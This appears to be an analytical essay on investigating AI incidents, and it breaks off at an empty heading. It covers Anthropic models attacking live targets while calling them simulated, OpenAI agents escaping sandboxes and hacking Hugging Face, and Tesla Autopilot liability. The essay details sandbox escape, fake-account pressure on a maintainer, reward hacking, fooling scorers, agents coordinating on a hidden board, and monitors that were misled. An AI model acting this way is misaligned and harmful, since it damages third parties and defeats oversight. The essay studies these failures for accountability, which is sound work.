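Soon after the model committed to the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% at a compaction, a step in which the model replaces a long record with its own summary so that it can keep working. Because compaction adds no new evidence about the outside world, the jump suggests that the answers depended on how the record was worded as well as on the facts in it.

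Other results support the same conclusion. The rate rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the questioner asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

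Anthropic concludes that when the model gives two contradictory answers, at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. This conclusion assumes that the model has a settled belief. A model that produces whatever answer best fits the preceding text could give the same contradictory answers without concealing anything.

Questioning a model can also prompt an answer that doesn't reflect what it had previously considered. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company 89% of the time and claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. The model could have been admitting something it already knew, but it could equally have been responding sensibly to a question it had never considered, since its chain of thought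 raised the issue of permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

### Rerunning edited records

Resampling tests whether such statements are related to the actions. The investigator edits the record, reruns the model from that point, and counts how often it still takes the same action. In the longer reruns, a second Claude model simulated the tools' replies. The table gives Anthropic's main results for Mythos 5.

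| Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, as the model was about to commit to the package | The model says the target may be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acts outside its sandbox about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating outright that the host is live on the public internet | The model never uploads the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looks for a simulated way to do so |
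| A user's reminder of which systems are in scope, placed last | It stops in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stops in 40% |
| No reminder | It stops in 0% |

The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because a model that acted because it thought the target was fake should have become more cautious when made to doubt this. The second result shows that the model was not completely indifferent to whether the target was real, since a flat statement that it was real did stop the original plan. Mythos 5 seems to have needed very little evidence to continue but certainty to stop. However, the inserted line described the host as "not a replica built for an exercise", which is odd in a tool's output, so the model may have taken it for a warning from whoever was running the test.

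Anthropic attributes the reminder's fading effect to momentum, meaning that the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. The turns between the reminder and the rerun presumably came from the original record, in which the model carried on as if there had been no reminder. A model that reads a record of itself ignoring a reminder may well keep ignoring it. Instructions might also lose force simply because other text follows them. Inserting a few turns of harmless, unrelated work after the reminder would help separate the two explanations.

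In the other incidents, resampling pointed to different causes. A record showing that the target company had existed for years made little difference to Opus 4.7, which had already accepted that the company was real. It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than altering data, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The lack of an exit therefore contributed to that incident, and probably to the fourth, in which the model tried to give up eight times.

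Behavior also changed when a different model continued from the same record. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. But on the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 usually did. These reruns lasted one turn and made each model continue another's work, so they are weak evidence of what any of them would have done from the start.

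### AISI's test of the same model

AISI separately investigated its own incident with Mythos 5. It had deliberately allowed the model internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

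In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the model had written at a compaction. The summary used words such as "persona" for real people, so one mistaken conclusion had become a premise for all the later work. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

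With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Anthropic's results on a different record also showed that evidence changed the model's answers, while an explicit statement or prohibition usually changed its actions.

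Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now have such files. The researchers found no comparably bad arguments that the maintainer was real. If the models had only been confused, some of their errors should have favoured that conclusion, so the one-sidedness of the errors is better evidence of bias than their number.

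Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Two ways of reading activations

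Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had internally represented doubts that did not appear in its written output. One tool it used was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a paragraph of ordinary English describing what a set of activations represents. The sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used on GPT-4o instead produces features that somebody has to label. An NLA's output is easier to read, but an NLA can confabulate, fluently describing something that is not there.

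The other tool, the template lens or T-lens, works one word at a time. For the word "perhaps", researchers average the activations that occur just before it in a large body of text. They then measure how closely the model's current activations resemble that average. A close match means the model is in a state that usually comes before "perhaps", even if it goes on to write something else.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and the NLA described the environment as real in 44 of them. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the NLA described a real one.

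Even if that description is accurate, what it describes may not be a hidden belief. The page was real and looked real, and a network can represent that a page looks genuine while concluding that it is an excellent copy. It would also help to measure the NLA's error rate on records in which the environment really was simulated and the model said so.

Anthropic also found possible signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. For these, the NLA produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

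For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but then continued. It appeared in none of the comparison answers, where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers to that question, a signal with the same 5% frequency would be missing from all of them about half the time by chance. Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

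### Which methods deserve more trust

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to implementation details and more open to interpretation.

Experience gives only weak support for this ranking. The chain of thought misled Anthropic in July. It also misled one of the company's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. Answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording of the question, and AISI found that the model could answer correctly and still continue attacking.

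Resampling differs from interpretability because it counts actions under two conditions, and no one has to decide what an activation means. Anthropic has the most confidence in results that compare a grader's scores across conditions, as resampling does, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts the scores in both conditions alike. However, an edited record may look artificial, and a model whose record already contains hundreds of bad actions may add another merely because of them. These weaknesses limit how far a result applies to other situations, whereas a model's account of its own motives may be wrong about the very situation it describes.

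How the four methods rank depends on what the investigator wants to know. Resampling is the strongest for finding out what would have changed an action. The chain of thought is more useful for deciding what to test, and without it nobody would have thought to vary Opus 4.7's authorisation. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly say they needed the reasoning to understand the incident, although they could not verify it.

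The chain of thought can also affect what a model does, whether or not it truthfully reports the model's reasons. When Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model stopped in every rerun. It never stopped when the reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it stopped in 14% of reruns when the opening was neutral.

### The search through training

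None of these experiments explains why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic looked for an origin in the model's training, first by comparing different models. It built 12 scenarios that give a model an incentive to explain away a rule or a fact, ran each five times, and had another model score the bias in the reasoning from 1 (none) to 10.

| Model | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Older models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
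| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

Bias scores trend downward, although Mythos 5 scored worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still scored slightly better than the older models, yet its incident worried Anthropic most. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% or less for every other model tested. Either the bias score misses something important, or biased reasoning is only part of the explanation and recklessness or greater skill accounts for the rest.

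Comparisons with newer models are also hard to interpret, because an improvement could come from better dispositions or from better detection of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs.

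Anthropic next compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Opus 5's average bias score fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, and Mythos 5.1's was low throughout. Reinforcement learning did not seem to produce the bias in those two models.

The third search used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and then broke it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The most common argument, in 42% of flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check. The argument that "this isn't real" accounted for only 0.5%.

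A separate search found behaviour closer to the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that used websites, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the site was simulated. It guessed passwords, invented card numbers and paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. The model was right that the sites were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that long practice in such settings biases its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

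The excuse became rarer during training, falling from 0.65% of episodes in the relevant tasks to 0.14%. Anthropic infers from such declines that training was not directly encouraging biased reasoning. This is reasonable evidence against the simple explanation that rewards made the habit more common. The training data could still be a cause, because a habit can start in an earlier stage and persist, and a few rewarded episodes may change behavior only in other settings, as happened with the insecure code. A more direct check would compare, for each faulty task, the rewards for attempts that used the excuse with the rewards for attempts that did not.

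### A treatment that works

The most promising lead came from a decision about Mythos 5. Anthropic had built alignment environments, which are training tasks meant to teach a model where to stop. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

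After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training from there with a wider set of alignment environments.

| Version | Average bias score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained onwards with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

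This is a small retraining of a leading commercial model to test what would have happened if its training had been different, which outside researchers could not have done. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

A treatment's success does not show what caused the problem, as with OpenAI's prompt edit and the stories about well-behaved AI. Training a model to accept failure could reduce biased reasoning whether the bias came from faulty tasks, pretraining or rewards for persistence. The shared checkpoint scored 5.2 before the two paths separated, so the bias arose earlier. Omitting the training to accept failure can explain why more of the bias was not removed.

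The effect of the omission is also hard to isolate because the released version differed from its rival in another way. Anthropic had changed the rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions, which may also have made the model less inclined to stop and check, though nobody has tested whether it did. The later experiment compared two training runs on 12 simulated scenarios and measured reasoning rather than attacks. Running the retrained model from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package would show whether the treatment changes that decision.

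For preventing recurrence, the missing training and the open internet connection are still reasonable candidates for root causes, and Anthropic can correct both without learning where the bias began. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models break out of sandboxes more than others, partly because a version of Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards carried out a simulated attack that no released model did. But it reports no confirmed root cause for that difference either.

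Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked the training information to test this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may be better able to test it. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

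METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's August risk report, but it draws only on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

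## The Hugging Face intrusion: many necessary conditions in one event

In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a larger intrusion by OpenAI's models. It involved hundreds of agents working together, whereas each of Claude's attacks involved one agent working alone. OpenAI also investigated and found contributing factors in nearly every layer, but it tested very few of them by changing something and measuring the result.

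### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified software flaw and retrieve a secret string, known as a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another. From 8 July they got past both barriers by using an internal server, which supplied them with software packages, as a message board and as a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without any human directing them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data.

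METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its role in it four days later.

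### OpenAI's findings by layer

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Their findings fall into four of the six layers.

| Layer | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning sometimes rewarded cheating | Cheating became more common during training |
| Fine-tuning | Agents learned to communicate without authorization | Serious cases became more common during a training run |
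| System prompt and scaffold | The test lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products | An experiment, and trials of the safeguards on recorded sessions |
| User input | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board |
| Deployment context | The internal server had unknown security flaws | Records of how the agents got out |
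| Deployment context | Staff did not act on early warnings | Internal records |

### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. The company found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and scaffold from its products. This is the best causal evidence OpenAI has published on the incident, because the company changed a condition and measured the effect.

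The result is hard to interpret. In the technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and neither account gives the underlying rates, the number of runs or the name of the model. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to the research model, so the experiment may have used a different one. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the scaffold together. The production prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and might alone account for most of the drop. Testing each change separately would show whether it does.

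Making each agent a hundred times less likely to break out would not make such an incident a hundred times less likely. Suppose OpenAI runs 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of breaking out. On average, 100 will do so. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the average falls to one, but the chance that at least one agent breaks out is still about 63% if the agents act independently. One may be enough to cause an incident, because it can leave instructions for the others.

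OpenAI had deliberately left out some safeguards because it wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, and a filter that blocks hacking would prevent that. An instruction to stay within bounds might not interfere with the measurement, since a model could still attack its assigned target. OpenAI could check this by comparing scores on solvable tasks with and without the instruction.

OpenAI tested two other safeguards only on recordings. It found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded session it tested. It also found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These trials show that the safeguards can detect such behaviour, but an alert prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June,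 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Tasks with no known solution

The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The records suggest this happened because agents that could not solve their task as intended looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the server and then to the board.

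This is a strong correlation, but agents also tend to work longer on unsolved tasks, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board. The comparison between amounts of reasoning is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI chose how much reasoning to allow. However, OpenAI does not say whether it allowed the same amounts on easy and hard tasks. It could separate the effect of unsolvable tasks from that of more reasoning by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same reasoning allowance.

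Another useful experiment would be to give agents a way to report that a task is impossible. In Anthropic's reruns, its research model always used such an option. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely, but it has not reported rerunning the July tasks with this option.

The 22% of tasks labeled unsolved may also understate how many were impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Both figures could be right if models had earlier obtained some flags by cheating, since OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct.

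### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But under the task instructions, they would fail if they used any method other than the intended one, and the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would check the record of their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, which OpenAI had not installed.

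METR relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, which can be a poor guide to motives, but the agents' actions also support METR's conclusion. Agents held back flags they knew were correct, and some warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, in case the scorer noticed. This would make little sense if they had only wanted the answers. OpenAI partly agrees with METR, noting in its summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag.

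The agents' mistake about the scorer probably passes the but-for test. If they had known that a correct flag was enough, most would have had no reason to go on. But correcting the mistake would be a bad remedy, because it would tell agents that cheating works. Better protection of the answers would not have helped, because the agents already had them. The motive is more useful for choosing what to change in training, where a developer can reward an agent for admitting failure.

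### What training may have contributed

OpenAI used a model to search millions of recorded sessions for an origin in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI writes that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July.

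That caution is justified. Probing could have increased because training rewarded it or because a more capable model finds more things to probe. Anthropic's inference from the falling rate of biased reasoning in Mythos 5 had the same weakness. Neither company changed the relevant rewards and repeated the training to see whether the trend changed.

The evidence on communication is similar. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from tasks in which agents had an official tool for working together. In the technical report, it adds that reinforcing improvised channels "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea. Training a version of the model without the cooperative tasks would test the first claim, and withholding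 rewards from sessions with unauthorized messages would test the second.

### How the layers affected one another

Sorting the findings by layer hides a connection between training and the July intrusion. Agents in training had set up an earlier message board on the same server in May and had found a way to reach the internet. The research model was trained during that period, so the server's flaws may have contributed twice, first by letting the model practise getting around its restrictions and then by giving it a way out in July. Faulty tasks also appeared at both stages. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to break through the server because its task depended on online files it had no permission to reach.

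OpenAI's first repair was a rough test of how much a single flaw mattered. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take control of the server and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another route to the internet and started a new board. The agents needed some flaw to escape, but closing a particular one delayed them very little because another was enough, as with the merged fires.

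OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept its description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and that month they also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it was a close precedent. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the server's failure in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

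OpenAI concedes that some of these signs should have prompted an earlier response. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings. No experiment can establish what would have happened if staff had stopped the tests on 27 June, but agents cannot attack anyone when they are not running. In Leveson's terms, the people with authority to stop the tests lacked the feedback they needed. If the aim is to prevent a recurrence, this lack of feedback is a better candidate for the root cause than any single flaw in the server, because correcting it would also help against flaws that nobody has found.

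### Anthropic's test of the reward-hacking explanation

The closest thing to a retraining experiment comes from another company, Anthropic, which built a simplified simulation of the attack. It made the hacking easy so that the simulation would test the model's willingness rather than its skill. Anthropic gave the model a task it could not complete honestly and warned it that using an unrelated flaw would not count. The model could find a message board where other agents had described how to attack a simulated Hugging Face that held the answer.

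None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. The width of that interval suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had about 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but chance could not plausibly explain the difference from 38%.

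The ordinary Opus 4.8 was one of the eight. Comparing it with the variant comes close to counterfactual retraining, and gives good evidence that training a model to hack rewards can make it willing to attack a third party. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. It does not show how much of the July attack reward hacking explains, for several reasons:

- *The amount of training.* Anthropic set out to produce a model that hacks rewards. OpenAI tries to remove such opportunities, and reports having fixed the vast majority of those it has observed. A smaller amount of the same training might have a much smaller effect, or none.
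- *The model.* OpenAI trained its research model for persistence and for working with other agents. Either could have produced the attack in combination with a little reward hacking, or made reward hacking unnecessary.
- *The motive.* In the simulation, a model had to break into Hugging Face to get the answer. In July the agents already had the answers and were trying to fool a scorer.
- *The setting.* Anthropic supplied the message board and instructions for the attack. OpenAI's agents had to invent both, and they influenced one another as they went along.

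Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although it behaved far worse than any other model in Anthropic's other simulated hacking exercise. A model's behaviour in one such scenario can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which is another reason the variant's 38% may not carry over well to OpenAI's real system.

OpenAI could run a better test by returning to an early checkpoint of the research model, continuing training without rewarding the cheats it has since found, and comparing the result with the original on ExploitGym in a properly sealed network. Anthropic's partial retraining of Mythos 5 was a similar test.

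### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

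The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute?

It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that agents may have followed one another's orders because they had been trained to collaborate, but METR could not pursue this.

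METR had good evidence of how the attack spread, from about 1,300 records of individual agents, with their full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, a few refused to take part and more than 90% soon joined in, even though their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

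METR could read the research model's records but had no access to the model itself, so it could not test what had persuaded the agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to attack a real company until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Rerunning the first agent many times with and without that message would show how much difference the message made. Anthropic and AISI ran experiments of this kind on Mythos 5.

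There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out having been misled by it. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though every case METR found was a small and obvious trial.

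OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from chains of thought. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, while editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

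### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had already proposed a much broader kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it would begin with the conduct of the agents and the safeguards in place, then ask three questions about causes:

- Can investigators trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it?
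- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably address the root causes?

The access METR considers necessary for this differs greatly from what it had at OpenAI.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Read complete records | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
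| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data (ablation) | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two rows matter most for finding an origin. A search of training data can show that the model was rewarded for similar behaviour, and OpenAI has already done one. An outside search would check whether the company had missed or played down anything, but it would still show only a correlation. An ablation could measure how much the rewarded behaviour contributed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

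Critics doubt that any company will agree to this voluntarily. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader objected to the narrow scope, the lack of ablations and the use of an implicated model to read the evidence. Another argued that METR's report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time, and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", backed by legislation if necessary. METR's findings on motive complicate OpenAI's account, which suggests the report had some independence. But editorial freedom would not have let METR answer questions OpenAI had excluded.

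Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony. It could demand training records and set its own questions, but those powers alone would not be enough. The NTSB had them, and its report on the Uber crash still did not explain why the software's labels changed. Arnold and Llerena also want the body to have the staff and resources to examine the systems involved. Examining OpenAI's research model would require permission to run it and enough computing power to retrain it.

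## How American courts have divided responsibility

A civil court already has some of the powers that Arnold and Llerena want for a federal AI investigator. It can order a company to hand over records and its employees to testify. But the court has to decide each case on the evidence the two sides bring, even if nobody has retrained the model or run it again. The plaintiff usually has to show only that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Three cases show how this works for learned systems. One concerns a fatal Tesla crash, and the other two concern teenagers who killed themselves after months of talking to chatbots.

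### Legal terms for cause and fault

American injury law divides causation into a question of fact and a question of policy. Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test. Proximate cause, also called legal cause, limits how far responsibility extends. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington said in *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023) that this limit rests on policy considerations. A judge can therefore agree with an engineer about every but-for cause and still not hold the person behind one of them liable. The table applies the main terms to the pharmacy's chatbot.

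| Term | What a court asks | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in fact | Would the harm have happened anyway? | Would the chatbot have warned the customer if it had seen the word "warfarin"? |
| Substantial factor | Did the conduct contribute significantly to the harm? | Did the ten-message limit matter if the system prompt also pushed ibuprofen? |
| Proximate cause | Was the harm foreseeable and closely enough connected to the conduct? | Could the pharmacy foresee that customers would mention a medicine only once? |
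| Intervening cause | Did a later act or event break the connection? | Did she take ten times the recommended dose? |
| General causation | Can this kind of thing cause this kind of harm? | Can ibuprofen cause bleeding in people on warfarin? |
| Specific causation | Did it do so this time? | Did it cause her bleeding? |
| Comparative fault | How should the parties share the blame? | How much blame does she bear for ignoring the label on the box? |

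People injured by a product can also sue its maker for selling it in a defective condition. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the Tesla case, sets out Florida's rules. A product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. A company has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

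### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting, Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

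The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off and displayed a message that did not explain why. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides' estate and Angulo settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla. Uber avoided a similar civil trial by settling with Elaine Herzberg's family.

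### Two accounts of the cause

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so in Tesla's view he, not the car, was driving. Tesla had designed its emergency braking only for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The company tested top-rated cars from 2019 and reported that none could have avoided the collision.

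The plaintiffs blamed several of Tesla's decisions:

- *Where Autopilot would work.* The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on Card Sound Road.
- *How the car monitored the driver.* McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot.
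- *How the car responded to danger.* It had detected the obstacles and did nothing about them.
- *What Tesla told drivers.* The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements encouraged people to trust the system too much.

Each account has a weak point. Tesla's tests support its claim that better braking was not available in 2019, but they don't show what would have happened if the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road. The plaintiffs' claim about that refusal depends on why McGee picked up his phone. Their expert Mary Cummings thought he did so because he trusted the car to cover for him, but she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving and that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

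The court let the jury decide. It reasoned that an injury can have several proximate causes, and that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out with certainty that McGee would have reached for his phone anyway. They needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, so Tesla would win if the probabilities were evenly balanced.

### The recovered crash data

After a crash, a Tesla sends the company a "snapshot" of its recordings, which the company can turn into a video showing what the car detected. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Tesla had maintained throughout the exchange of evidence that it never received the complete snapshot from McGee's car, although the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for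 the plaintiffs found the data on a chip from the car.

Tesla stresses that the court rejected the accusation that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that the court found the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. The plaintiffs still argued to the jury that Tesla's handling of the data showed the company knew it was at fault. Tesla calls this the most serious error of the trial.

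The data also mattered for causation. Without it, jurors could have assumed that the car failed to detect the Tahoe. Cummings relied on the video when she testified that the car had clearly malfunctioned, because it recognised the obstacles and still did nothing. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep this kind of record for AI agents, and the case shows why it helps if someone outside the company can get a copy.

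### The 2025 verdict

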